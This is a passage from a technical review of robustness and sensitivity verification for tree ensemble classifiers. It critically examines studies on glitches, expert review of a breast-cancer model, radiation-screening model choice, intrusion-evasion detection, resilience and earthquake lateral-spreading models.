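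In a sample of 9,900 points, this would mean roughly 8,000 violations, but Chandra and colleagues report 125. The discrepancy exists whether they counted counterexamples or unproved points, because a sound tool cannot prove robustness at a point that has a counterexample. They must have tested far fewer points, used a different scale or different data, or missed most of the violations.

The robust webspam model also has more violations than the ordinary one, with 461 in a smaller sample, even though its average r* in Chen and colleagues' experiments was about 20 times as large. Swapping the two rows would give the expected order, but 461 violations would still be far too few for the ordinary model.

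The pooled figure of 80% is therefore unreliable. Without the two "binary" models, the anticipated share falls to 53%, but this still includes the doubtful counts for diabetes and webspam. The true shares for these ten models are unknown. The trained models and datasets are public, so someone could repeat the count by recording a concrete counterexample for each violation, removing repeated test points, and listing the training points in each neighbourhood with their distances.

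## Case studies: expert review and use in the field

Someone who knows the subject can judge directly whether a change in prediction is a mistake, while the labels of nearby training points give only indirect evidence. Three oncologists judged such changes for a cancer model, and researchers did so for more than a thousand altered images. Two other studies used robustness checks for practical purposes, one to choose a model that screens vehicles for radioactive material and the other to detect manipulated network traffic. All of these studies used stored data, not live systems.

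### What a glitch is

Suppose a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65, and the three are otherwise alike. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* uses this example to introduce glitches. A glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which differ only in one feature i. As that feature rises, the output f falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points:

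magnitude = min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺i − x⁻i|.

The three-tree example has a glitch in x1. When x2 is 0.80, the sum is +0.5 at x1 = 0.45, −2.0 at 0.50 and +0.5 at 0.56. Both jumps are 2.5 and the outer points are 0.11 apart, so the magnitude is about 23. The example has no glitch in x2, because raising x2 never lowers the sum.

A glitch in which the predicted class changes and then changes back is also a robustness violation for any test point whose neighbourhood contains all three inputs. But a violation can occur without a glitch. The admissions rule with a single cut-off, for example, leads to violations but no glitches, because the output never falls as the grade rises.

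Chandra and colleagues also prove that if a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2. The middle point divides the distance D between the outer points into two parts. The shorter part is at most D/2, so the jump across it is at most LD/2. This limit does not help with tree ensembles, because their outputs jump at thresholds and no finite L applies.

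### How Vikriti searches

Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, extends the mixed-integer program by Kantchelian and colleagues. It makes three copies of the program's variables, one for each point of the glitch. Extra constraints require the points to match on every feature but one, and the middle point to fall in a different class from the outer two. Vikriti can search the whole input space or only the neighbourhood of a test point.

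Vikriti searches only for glitches that change the predicted class, so it leaves out some that meet the definition. In the three-tree example with x2 = 0.50, the sum falls from −1.0 to −3.5 and returns to −1.0 as x1 rises. This is a glitch, but Vikriti would not report it because the class stays negative.

A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle point. A single tree can produce a glitch, although the paper states that these thresholds must belong to different trees. For example, if the middle leaf of tree 3 gave −1 instead of +0.3, the tree's output would go from −0.5 to −1 and then to +1 as x2 rises.

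Finding a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. As in the proof for robustness, Chandra and colleagues translate a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble:

1. Each clause becomes two trees with a shared part, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
2. A new feature r switches these parts on and off. The first tree of each pair is active when r is low and the second when r is high. In between, all trees output 0.
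3. As r rises, the sum therefore goes from the number of true clauses to 0 and back.

With m clauses, the sum drops by m if some assignment makes every clause true, and by at most m − 1 otherwise. The thresholds on r are placed so that only a drop of m reaches the required magnitude. The error about single trees does not affect this proof, because r is the only feature with more than one threshold.

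The choice of solver made a large difference to running time. For the ordinary diabetes model, Vikriti took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature with Gurobi and 19 minutes with the SMT solver Z3. For the two ijcnn1 models, Z3 reached the limit of 5,000 seconds on all 22 features, while Gurobi finished every one and found glitches in 12 features of each model. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and Gurobi ran out of time on 5 of 15 models.

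### Why there are fewer glitches than violations

Chandra and colleagues searched ten models for glitches around sampled test points and counted robustness violations in the same models. They report 177 glitches and 5,440 violations, and conclude that glitches identify likely errors more precisely than violations do.

The counts do not support this conclusion. Every local glitch that Vikriti can find is also a violation, so glitches were bound to be rarer. A random 3% of the violations would be just as rare but no more likely to be mistakes. A better test would compare the share of real mistakes among the glitches with the share among the other violations. The paper classifies the violations by nearby training labels, but it does not classify the 177 glitches this way. One of its plots even shows a glitch that matches the pattern in the training data.

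The ratio also varies widely between models. The ordinary webspam model had 72 glitches and 125 violations. The two "binary" models had 3,136 violations between them and no local glitches. Some of the violation counts are doubtful, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Vikriti searched the whole input space and found glitches in 249 of the 357 features of the ordinary "binary" model and in 68 of the 76 features of the robust webspam model, although neither model had any near the sampled test points. Many glitches may therefore lie where real inputs rarely or never occur.

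### The oncologists' review

The breast-cancer case concerns an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. Its features describe cells in an image of a sample taken with a fine needle. One feature, mean concave points, measures the average number of dents in the cells' outlines. More dents usually mean cancer is more likely.

Chandra and colleagues found a record for which a small increase in this feature changed the prediction twice:

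| Mean concave points | Model output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 0.80 | Malignant |
| 0.05259 | 0.29 | Benign |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 | Malignant |

The feature rises by only about 6% from the first row to the last, and all other features stay the same. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Anyone who has the model can run it on the three inputs and confirm the glitch. The oncologists add their judgement that no medical reason explains the drop. But the paper does not report what they saw, how the researchers worded the question, or whether the oncologists also judged ordinary changes in prediction for comparison.

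Three oncologists' opinions on one case cannot show how often glitches are errors. If the three were a random sample of their profession, their agreement would show with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of oncologists would agree about this case. They reviewed only one glitch, and the researchers probably chose a striking example. To estimate how often glitches are errors, the researchers could show experts a random mixture of glitches, other violations and harmless changes without saying which is which.

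The record in this case could not belong to a real patient. Its standard error for the cell radius is −0.6, but a standard error cannot be negative. The dataset also gives a "worst" value for each measurement, the average of the three largest values in the image. In this record, the worst cell area (653.59) is smaller than the average cell area (698.8), which is also impossible.

The glitch may still affect real patients, because a realistic record might reach the same leaves as the impossible one. Repeating the search with constraints that exclude impossible records would show whether a realistic one does.

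A related problem is sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone can alter the output by more than a chosen amount. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out that here, too, a single pair of inputs may not describe the whole model. Their tool, XCount, divides the input space at every threshold and estimates how many of the resulting regions are sensitive.

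The result depends on how much the output must change to count as sensitive. In the three-tree example, moving x1 into or out of the middle column changes the sum by 2.5. All nine boxes are therefore sensitive to x1 if the output has to change by more than 2, but only the three in the top row can change class. XCount also gives each region the same weight, whether it contains thousands of real records or none. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses unrealistic examples by searching for pairs close to the data.

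### True and false positives in image classification

A small change to an image can justify a different prediction. If a handwritten 0 already resembles a 6, for example, the change may make 6 a reasonable answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens.

This test uses an oracle, an ideal expert who lists every acceptable label for an image. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's prediction for the altered image is on the list, and a true positive if it is not. The result depends on the counterexample itself, whereas the classification by training labels depends only on the points around it.

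No expert could review thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used other neural networks as a stand-in. For MNIST, they accepted a label if at least three of nine networks chose it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they required four of thirteen. They also checked the results by eye for one network on each dataset:

| | MNIST, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
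| False positives according to the stand-in | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives according to the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |
| False positives that the stand-in missed | 44 | 27 |

The paper gives the manual rate for MNIST as 12.86%, but its own counts give 11.4%. Its main rates for the stand-in, 6.9% and 1.95%, also cover only these two networks. Across all networks and values of ε, the stand-in classed 5.7% of the counterexamples for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 as false positives. The manual check suggests these rates are too low, since the stand-in missed more than half of the false positives on both datasets.

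A false positive does not prove that the network is robust around the original image, because the neighbourhood may contain another counterexample that is a real mistake. Afzal and colleagues tested this by allowing any label that the stand-in accepted for the original image and searching only for predictions outside that list. For the MNIST network in the table, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%, but the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682.

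This weakens their conclusion that ordinary robustness checks can be so strict that trustworthy models fail them. In each of six tests on about 1,000 MNIST images, the relaxed check proved only 7 to 33 more images robust. Most networks that failed at an ambiguous image also made a real mistake nearby.

The definitions apply unchanged to tree ensembles, and Afzal and colleagues note that decision trees and random forests could also be part of the stand-in. The relaxed search is also easy to adapt, because a verifier that checks each rival class separately can skip the classes that the oracle accepts. With only two classes, the verifier would have nothing left to check for an ambiguous input.

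The percentages do not apply to the tests of tree ensembles by Ranzato and Zanella, which allowed every pixel to change by about 0.4% of the brightness range, compared with 3% or 5% in the MNIST tests. A change of 0.4% can hardly turn one digit into another, so a false positive would usually require an image that was already ambiguous.

Tabular data also makes it harder to find an oracle. Most people can recognise a digit, but few can tell from a list of packet counts whether a connection is malicious. Other models could serve as oracles, but those trained on the same data may share the mistakes of the model under test.

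### Choosing a model to screen vehicles

Experts can also decide in advance which changes should not affect a prediction. Gisolfi used the Tree Ensemble Accreditor in this way for radiation detectors at US ports of entry. The detectors scan passing vehicles, and staff inspect those that set off an alarm. Many harmless loads are slightly radioactive, so a good model could prevent many unnecessary inspections, but it must not let a dangerous source through.

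The test data contained more than 100,000 scans, including simulated threats, and each scan had over 300 features. When every feature could change by 0.001 standard deviations, the model was robust on 99.4% of the scans. At 0.01 standard deviations the figure was 22.3%, and at 0.1 it was 6.1%. The experiment required over a million checks, which took 2 hours and 28 minutes on 88 processors.

The physicists on the project had asked whether a dangerous source could escape detection in a different type of vehicle, which these percentages do not show. To test this, Gisolfi let only about ten vehicle features change, by up to three standard deviations, and kept the radiation measurements fixed. Of six candidate models, M1, M3 and M5 were robust on every test scan, and the other three failed on a few.

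In one of these failures, the model changed its answer from dangerous to safe when two features were low, one describing the size of the load and the other the size of the vehicle. The failure occurred only when the vehicle size was between 0 and 5.6. The check allowed this feature to change by 432 in either direction, so the interval covers less than 1% of the range and random tests would rarely find it. Gisolfi does not name the features exactly, for security reasons, so readers cannot tell whether such a small vehicle exists.

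Gisolfi then compared the models on a second property: ideally, a model is robust when it is right and not when it is wrong, so that a small amount of noise could explain its errors but not its successes. The table shows the results when each feature could change by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. The alarm threshold used here gives false alarms for 0.1% of safe vehicles.

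| Model | Accuracy | Robust to vehicle changes | Robust: detected threats | Robust: cleared safe vehicles | Robust: false alarms | Robust: missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 98.69% | 99.983% | 50.2% | 58.0% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| M1 | 98.66% | 100% | 1.6% | 79.8% | 1.0% | 26.4% |
| M2 | 98.68% | 99.998% | 53.8% | 70.8% | 8.4% | 21.2% |
| M3 | 98.63% | 100% | 1.8% | 82.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
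| M4 | 98.62% | 99.956% | 2.0% | 63.0% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| M5 | 98.60% | 100% | 34.6% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 28.8% |

The models differ by less than 0.1 percentage points in accuracy, but different models do best on the two properties. M0 and M2 come closest to being robust only when their predictions are correct, but both fail the vehicle check on a few scans. M5 passes that check and is robust on about a third of the threats it detects, so it may be a reasonable compromise. M1 and M3 also pass, but a modest change to the measurements could make them miss almost any of the threats they now detect.

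The second property could also help staff prioritize alarms. With M0, robust predictions are about seven times as common among detected threats as among false alarms, so a robust alarm is more likely to be a real threat than one that a small change could cancel.

Some of these comparisons are based on few cases. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100,000 safe vehicles produce about 100 false alarms. Gisolfi sampled 1,000 points for each outcome, repeating points when an outcome had fewer than 1,000, so the difference between 7.4% and 8.4% may come from a single vehicle.

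The interquartile range causes another problem because, as Gisolfi notes, some features have the same value in a large share of the scans. If that share is more than three quarters, the interquartile range is zero, and the check does not let the feature change at all.

Changing the alarm threshold can also change which predictions are robust. Gisolfi does not report the vehicle check at the thresholds used for the second comparison, so an operator would have to repeat the check for their chosen model and threshold before relying on the result.

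### Iceman and the regions around known attacks

A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, changed VoTE so that it continues and collects every region of the neighbourhood where the prediction is wrong. Their tool, Iceman, uses these violating regions to recognise traffic that someone may have manipulated:

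1. For each correctly classified record in the training and validation data, VoTE finds all the violating regions within ε.
2. Iceman stores the regions around attacks separately from those around benign records.
3. When a new record arrives, the original model classifies it as usual.
4. Iceman compares the record with the regions that could have produced this prediction by mistake. For a record classified as benign, these are the regions around known attacks.
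5. If the match is close enough, Iceman flags the record as probably manipulated and assumes that the model's prediction is wrong.

Combining the prediction with the flag gives four annotations:

| Model's prediction | Flagged? | Annotation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Likely true positive | High (red) |
| Attack | Yes | Likely false positive | Lower (orange) |
| Benign | Yes | Likely false negative | High (red) |
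| Benign | No | Likely true negative | No alert (green) |

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on four datasets, two from computer networks and two from the internal networks of cars. They compared it with Groot, the robust training method, and with OC-Score, a detector that looks for unusual combinations of leaves. Half of the test records were manipulated. The last three columns show how often each method correctly told attacks from benign traffic.

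| Dataset | Source of traffic | ε | Groot | OC-Score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | Computer network | 0.0001 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | Connected devices | 0.001 | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| HCRL Survival Analysis | 2010 Hyundai Sonata | 0.00015 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | 2019 Ford | 0.005 | 74% | 56% | 100% |

Iceman was also 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score, which compares each new record with a large set of training records. Iceman takes 33 to 155 minutes to collect its regions, but does this only once, before use.

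An accuracy of 98% can still mean many false alarms, because attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic. On CIC-IoT-2023, 4% of benign records ended up labelled as attacks. If one connection in 1,000 were an attack, this rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every real attack. Iceman is only part of the cause, since the original detector already mislabelled 7% of benign records in ordinary test data.

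Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also report that Iceman eliminated false alarms, for example from 7,552 to zero on APA-DDoS. But the original detector had a false-positive rate of 0.00 on ordinary data from this dataset, so nearly all of these alarms must have come from benign records that the researchers had manipulated. The result does not show that Iceman would reduce the everyday false alarms that overwhelm security staff.

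### Do manipulated inputs lie near the stored regions?

Iceman assumes that manipulated records lie in or near the violating regions. This is certain for the records used to build the regions. VoTE searches the whole neighbourhood, so any change within ε that alters a correct prediction must lead into one of the regions. For a new record, it depends on how closely the record resembles the stored data. At ε = 0.0001, only an almost identical stored record would guarantee a match.

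The experiments are a weak test of the assumption. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani created the manipulated test records with VoTE and Veritas, using the same ε they had used to build the regions. A real attacker may make larger changes or alter the traffic in ways these tools do not imitate. Traffic datasets can also contain many near-identical records, which would make new records look familiar. The researchers tuned Iceman's decision threshold for each dataset and do not say whether they used separate data for the tuning.

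Iceman stores a list of intervals for each feature and adds up the weights of the features whose values in the record fall inside them. This total also does not measure how near the record is to a region, because a value just outside an interval counts the same as one far away. The lists do not record which intervals belong to the same region. If one region has x1 near 0.1 and x2 near 0.9, and another has x1 near 0.9 and x2 near 0.1, a record with both values near 0.1 matches on both features although it lies in neither region.

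The paper calls this sum a distance and flags records whose distance is below the threshold. But the formula as printed gives the highest values to records inside a region, so the program must either reverse the formula or flag records above the threshold.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's later paper, *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, presents Maverick, which learns the combinations of leaves that normal records reach and flags unusual ones, without using violating regions. Maverick was 85 to 563 times faster than OC-Score and about equally accurate.

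The later tests were more realistic in that the researchers created the manipulated records with a substitute model trained on different data, as an attacker without access to the real detector might. On CIC-IoV-2024, OC-Score reached 100% accuracy, compared with 56% in the Iceman experiments. The new detector had 254 trees instead of 25, and the manipulations were different, so either could explain the improvement. Iceman's large lead over OC-Score on this dataset may therefore depend on the set-up. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani did not include Iceman in the new tests.

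## How far the results extend to real data

A proof of robustness covers one neighbourhood of one input to one trained model. Its practical value depends on whether real changes stay inside that neighbourhood, whether the test points resemble future inputs, and how much training data fell in that part of the input space.

### Possible and impossible changes

Using one ε for every feature assumes that equal changes on the scaled features are equally plausible. This often fails for tabular data. Suppose a lender scales every feature of a loan application to run from 0 to 1 and checks one applicant at ε = 0.06:

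| Feature | Full range | Applicant | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $0 to $200,000 | $50,000 | $38,000 to $62,000 |
| Total debt | $0 to $200,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 to $32,000 |
| Debt divided by income | 0 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Age | 18 to 98 | 40 | 35.2 to 44.8 |
| Dependants | 0 to 10 | 2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Self-employed | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.06 |

This neighbourhood contains many impossible applications. If a tree tests whether the applicant has at most 2.5 dependants, a verifier can return a counterexample with 2.6 dependants. It can also raise income to $60,000 and the debt-to-income ratio to 0.50 while leaving debt unchanged, although the true ratio would be 0.33. Linked pixels caused the same problem for the rotated images. The neighbourhood also leaves out ordinary events, such as the birth of a third child or a move to self-employment.

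A proof for the whole box covers every real application in it, but a counterexample may be an application that nobody could submit. The share of points proved robust is therefore a lower bound on the share whose predictions stay the same under all realistic changes within ε. It doesn't measure robustness to larger changes.

Some of these problems have exact solutions. For a feature that takes only whole numbers, one can round every threshold down, so that "at most 2.3" and "at most 2.6" both become "at most 2". This removes the gap between the two thresholds without changing the model's output for whole-number inputs. For a category encoded as several yes-or-no features, a solver can require exactly one of them to be "yes". For the ratio, one can replace the test "debt divided by income is at most 0.45" with "debt is at most 0.45 times income", which is linear. The regions are then no longer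 boxes, so this works with a mixed-integer or SMT solver but not with tools that split the input space into boxes.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* gives each numerical feature its own tolerance, for example 10% of its range, and categorical features a tolerance of zero. In its loan example, income runs from 0 to 1,000 and age from 0 to 100, so income may differ by 100 and age by ten years. Setting tolerances by range is easy, but the tolerance then depends on the most extreme values, so one very rich applicant would widen the income tolerance for everyone.

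### Costs and budgets

The choice of norm also implies an assumption about how inputs change. L∞ suits measurement errors that affect every feature a little. L0 suits changes made by someone who falsifies a few fields, and L1 suits changes made by someone with limited effort to divide between fields. Many real situations combine these limits. For example, an applicant might misstate two fields, but only by amounts the lender would not notice.

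Calzavara and colleagues describe such cases by giving each feature i a cost ci and an interval Ii of allowed changes, and giving the attacker a total budget b. The attacker may change any set of features whose costs add up to at most b. Suppose an applicant can overstate income by up to $5,000 at a cost of 1, or hide up to $3,000 of debt at a cost of 2. With a budget of 2, the applicant can do either but not both. An interval of [0, 0] means the attacker cannot change the feature, which might suit age if the lender checks identity documents.

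This description assumes that an attacker can make a large change to a feature as easily as a small one, and can change each feature without affecting the others. It also uses the same interval for everyone, although overstating income by $5,000 is more conspicuous for someone who earns $20,000 than for someone who earns $200,000.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind treeVerification, let the limits depend on the direction of the change in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. They point out that removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. For each feature and direction, the user can rate the cost as negligible, low, medium or high. The lower the cost, the further the box extends in that direction. Any verifier that accepts a separate interval for each feature can search such a box.

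Chen, Wang and colleagues use these boxes in training. When the program evaluates a split, it finds the training points that could cross the threshold at an acceptable cost and assumes they end up on whichever side makes the split worse. They trained 19 models with different cost settings to detect spam links on Twitter. Evading the best of these models cost an attacker 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary model.

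That figure measures the attacker's effort in costs that the researchers assigned, so it is only as reliable as those costs. Some of the gain may also come from the training algorithm rather than the costs. With a plain L∞ limit, the same algorithm increased the average distance needed to evade boosted models 2.78-fold on four other datasets. Allowing larger changes during training generally lowered accuracy and did not always make the model more robust, so users need to try several settings.

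Sensible limits on each feature can still allow absurd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Varshney and colleagues aim to avoid such examples by searching only near the training data, which assumes that future inputs will resemble it. That may be reasonable for measurement noise, but an attacker has no reason to stay close to past records, and a genuine applicant can be unusual. If the search finds nothing, it has only ruled out examples near the training data.

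### When robustness depends on the test set

Even with a realistic neighbourhood, a robustness percentage applies only to the test points that the researchers used. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with two test sets whose points lie close together, where the same decision tree is robust on 70% of the points in one set and 40% in the other. They propose a stricter measure, resilience, which also covers test points that could have been drawn instead.

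Resilience involves two distances. Let ε be the largest change an attacker can make, and let ρ be how far the test point itself might have been from its actual position. (The paper calls these δ and ε.) A model f is resilient at x if

- f is robust at x, meaning that its prediction is correct and stable there, and
- f is stable at every point z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ρ.

The second condition does not require correct predictions because the true labels of these other points are unknown.

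In the three-tree example, changing only one feature never changes the prediction at (0.50, 0.50). But at (0.60, 0.60), which is 0.10 away in each feature, raising x2 to 0.80 changes the sum from −0.2 to +0.5 and so changes the prediction. Against an attacker who can change one feature by 0.20, the model is therefore robust at (0.50, 0.50) but not resilient there for ρ = 0.10.

Calzavara and colleagues check resilience by mapping the parts of the input space where the model might be unstable. The analysis uses only the model and the allowed changes, so the same map works for any test set. For a single tree, it records which inputs can reach each leaf without an attack, which can reach it after an attack, and how much of the budget the attack uses. An input may be unstable if it can reach two leaves with different classes.

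The earlier single-tree example has the same thresholds as the tree in their paper, with x1 tested at 10 and x2 tested at 5 or 8. If an attacker can change one feature by up to 1, the tree is unstable in these areas:

- x1 ≤ 10 and 4 < x2 ≤ 6
- x1 > 10 and 7 < x2 ≤ 9
- 9 < x1 ≤ 11 and 5 < x2 ≤ 8

The input (8, 3.8) lies outside all three areas, so the prediction there is stable. But with ρ = 0.5, the test point could have been (8, 4.3), which lies in the first area, so the tree is not resilient at (8, 3.8). It is resilient at (8, 3) if the prediction there is correct, since x2 stays at or below 3.5.

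For a forest, the program starts with the unstable areas of every tree, because the forest's prediction can change only if at least one tree's does. It then removes the areas where the majority vote stays the same and splits those it cannot decide. If it stops early, it treats the undecided areas as unstable, which keeps its proofs sound but can underestimate resilience.

### Experiments on resilience

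To test how much luck affects measured robustness, Calzavara and colleagues moved every test point by a random amount of up to ρ, kept its label, and measured robustness again. They repeated this 100 times for each model. On the diabetes dataset, with an attacker who could change one feature by 0.03, an ordinary forest of seven trees was robust on 64.9% of the original test points. With ρ = 0.04, robustness ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%, and accuracy ranged from 68.8% to 72.7%.

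The results depend more on which records are in the test set than this experiment suggests. The diabetes test set has only 154 records, so a robustness of 65% has a sampling error of about 7.5 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence. Resilience does not remove this error, because it covers only test points close to the ones already drawn, and a new sample could include quite different patients. Reducing it requires more test data.

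The next table shows the results for forests of seven trees, with ordinary training and with TREANT, a robust training method. Cod-RNA is a dataset of RNA sequences. The lower figure for resilience comes from the stability analysis. The upper figure is the share of test points where neither the point itself nor any of its 100 random replacements revealed a failure.

| Dataset | ρ | Training | Accuracy | Robust | Resilient |
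|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.01 | Ordinary | 71.4% | 64.9% | 62.3–63.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | TREANT | 72.7% | 71.4% | 66.2–67.5% |
| Cod-RNA | 0.01 | Ordinary | 77.5% | 68.6% | 61.2–64.0% |
| Cod-RNA | 0.01 | TREANT | 75.0% | 71.4% | 69.7–69.8% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 92.6% | 88.1–92.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | TREANT | 97.0% | 95.6% | 87.4–88.9% |

On the breast-cancer data, robust training improved robustness by three percentage points but may have left resilience no better. The effect is clearer for single trees of depth 5, where the upper and lower figures coincide. Robust training raised their robustness from 91.1% to 94.1% but lowered their resilience from 87.4% to 79.3%, possibly because it places thresholds just out of the attacker's reach from the data, so a slight shift of a test point brings them within reach.

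The stability analysis took less than a second for single trees trained on the diabetes data. It took seconds for forests of 9 trees and about 16 minutes for forests of 17, using 20 processor threads. These models are small compared with the ensembles of hundreds of trees that ordinary verifiers have handled.

An exact check may be simpler, because resilience is the same as ordinary robustness at ε + ρ if the attacker can change all features by up to ε. If the model is stable at every point within ρ, moving between these points in steps of at most ε never changes the prediction, so the prediction is constant up to a distance of ε + ρ. Conversely, if the prediction is constant up to that distance, the model is resilient, since every point the attacker can reach lies within it. Calzavara and colleagues write that ordinary verifiers cannot readily prove resilience, because they check one input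 at a time and there are infinitely many points within ρ, but for this attacker a single check at ε + ρ covers all of those points.

If the attacker can change only one feature, as in the experiments, the same argument gives one box per feature, in which that feature may move by ε + ρ and the others by ρ. The diabetes data has eight features, so eight ordinary checks per test point would determine whether the model is resilient there.

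### Properties that cover all inputs

Other methods search the whole input space instead of starting from test points. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) does this to find sensitivity, meaning that changing only a chosen set of features, by any amount, can alter the prediction. The slides *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, also by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, describe two 25-year-old men who apply for a loan. The model confidently approves the one who spends $55,000 and confidently rejects the one who spends $50,000.

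The definition includes a margin p to exclude changes between two uncertain predictions. The positive-class probability must be at least 0.5 + p for one input and at most 0.5 − p for the other. The three-tree example is sensitive to x2 when p = 0, because raising x2 can change the sum from −0.2 to +0.5. If the model uses the usual sigmoid function to convert sums to probabilities, a sum of +0.5 gives about 0.62. This is below the 0.65 required when p = 0.15, so the example is not sensitive at that margin.

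The problem is NP-complete even for a single feature. Ahmad and colleagues prove this with a reduction from 3-SAT much like the one for robustness, but they add a clause consisting of a single new variable. When this variable is false, the output is always negative, so changing it can alter the class only if some assignment makes all the original clauses true.

Another claim is that the problem remains NP-hard when the number of trees is fixed and their depth can grow. This is unlikely if the input size includes the number of leaves, because a program could then try every pair of leaf combinations in polynomial time.

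Two other tools measure how widespread such problems are. XCount, by Naik and colleagues, counts sensitive regions, and BoxQTE, from *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measures volume. SensPB in the table is by Ahmad and colleagues.

| Tool | What it reports | Models tested | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensPB | Whether the chosen features alone can change the class of any input | 4 to 200 trees | About 3 s for the smallest models; over an hour for some features of HIGGS and ijcnn1 |
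| XCount | The estimated number of regions where a limited change to the chosen features alters the output by more than a set amount | 10 to 100 trees | 1,552 of 3,194 cases solved within 30 minutes each |
| BoxQTE | The share of the input space where no allowed change alters the prediction | 50 trees of depth 3 | 131 s on average, with up to 17 parallel tasks |

In the experiments, each of XCount's estimates was guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. XCount limits changes to the input by the number of thresholds crossed rather than by distance, and the experiments set that limit to one. It solved fewer than half of the cases in which the ensemble had more than 400 different tests.

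Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But XCount gives every region the same weight, so that 1% could contain most of a bank's applicants or none of them.

BoxQTE gives upper and lower bounds that tighten as it runs, and it can ignore predictions with low confidence. For one bank marketing model, it found that 91.8% of the input space kept the same prediction whatever the customer's age. For an income model, changing race or gender never changed the prediction, which would happen if none of the trees tested these features. That check took less than 0.1 seconds. The number of box pairs typically grows exponentially with ensemble size, which limits the method to fairly small models.

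The volume of the stable region can also be misleading, because real records may not be spread evenly over the input space. If both features in the three-tree example run from 0 to 1, the prediction is stable at ε = 0.10 on 75.5% of the square. Yet it is stable for every real record if they all have x2 below 0.6, and for none if they all have x2 between 0.7 and 0.8. Local checks on a representative test set avoid this problem because they give more weight to common inputs, but they can miss failures at inputs missing from the sample.

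### A violation with almost no data around it

An example from earthquake engineering shows both the value and the difficulty of searching everywhere. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) studied models that predict whether the ground will shift sideways during an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, each with four features: groundwater depth, ground slope, shaking strength, and distance to the nearest free face, such as a river bank.

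Kumar wrote down rules that a sensible model should follow. One is that the model should not predict spreading at a site more than 2.5 km from a free face if the shaking is below 0.35 times the acceleration due to gravity. He first tested an XGBoost model of 100 trees on a regular grid with 200 values per feature. This search took 184 seconds and found no violations among 1.6 billion points, although only 32.6 million of them met the rule's conditions. The SMT solver Z3 then found a violation in 0.19 seconds, at a distance of 2.501 km, where the model gave spreading a probability of 54%.

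The grid missed the violations because they lie in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km, and the grid sampled distances about 0.017 km apart. A grid with one point between each pair of neighbouring thresholds would have found them, since the output is constant between thresholds. The result is evidence against regular grids rather than against testing in general.

Only four training sites meet the rule's conditions, and the ground did not spread at any of them. Kumar treats the violation as a sign that the model adds up positive contributions where data are sparse. There is a good case for calling this a defect, because the model contradicts both the engineering rule and the few relevant observations. Engineers may also depend on a model most where they have little local experience to check it against. If the rule is a firm safety requirement, the model fails it with a single violation.

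But the violation may have no practical importance. The strip is five metres wide and covers only nearly flat ground, and the probability is barely above 50%. The limit of 2.5 km is a judgement based on the Christchurch data. Going by Kumar's description of the strip, moving the limit to 2.51 km would remove the violation, and rerunning the solver could confirm this within seconds.

Retraining the model to prevent such violations could also do more harm than good. Kumar trained a version in which the predicted risk could only move in the physically expected direction as groundwater depth, distance or shaking increased. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%, or about 190 more errors among the 1,459 test sites, and the new model still violated the rule. A simpler remedy, which Kumar mentions as a possible extension, is to override the model's output whenever the rule applies. For this rule, the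 override would affect only four of the training sites.

Another of Kumar's rules gives stronger evidence of a defect. Under this rule, the model should not predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep, but it predicted spreading with a probability of 91% at a depth of 5.65 m. The model also broke the rule at every limit Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m, so a small adjustment to the limit would not help. Counting broken rules is less useful than checking how far a violation extends, how confident the model is there, and whether a real site could have those values.

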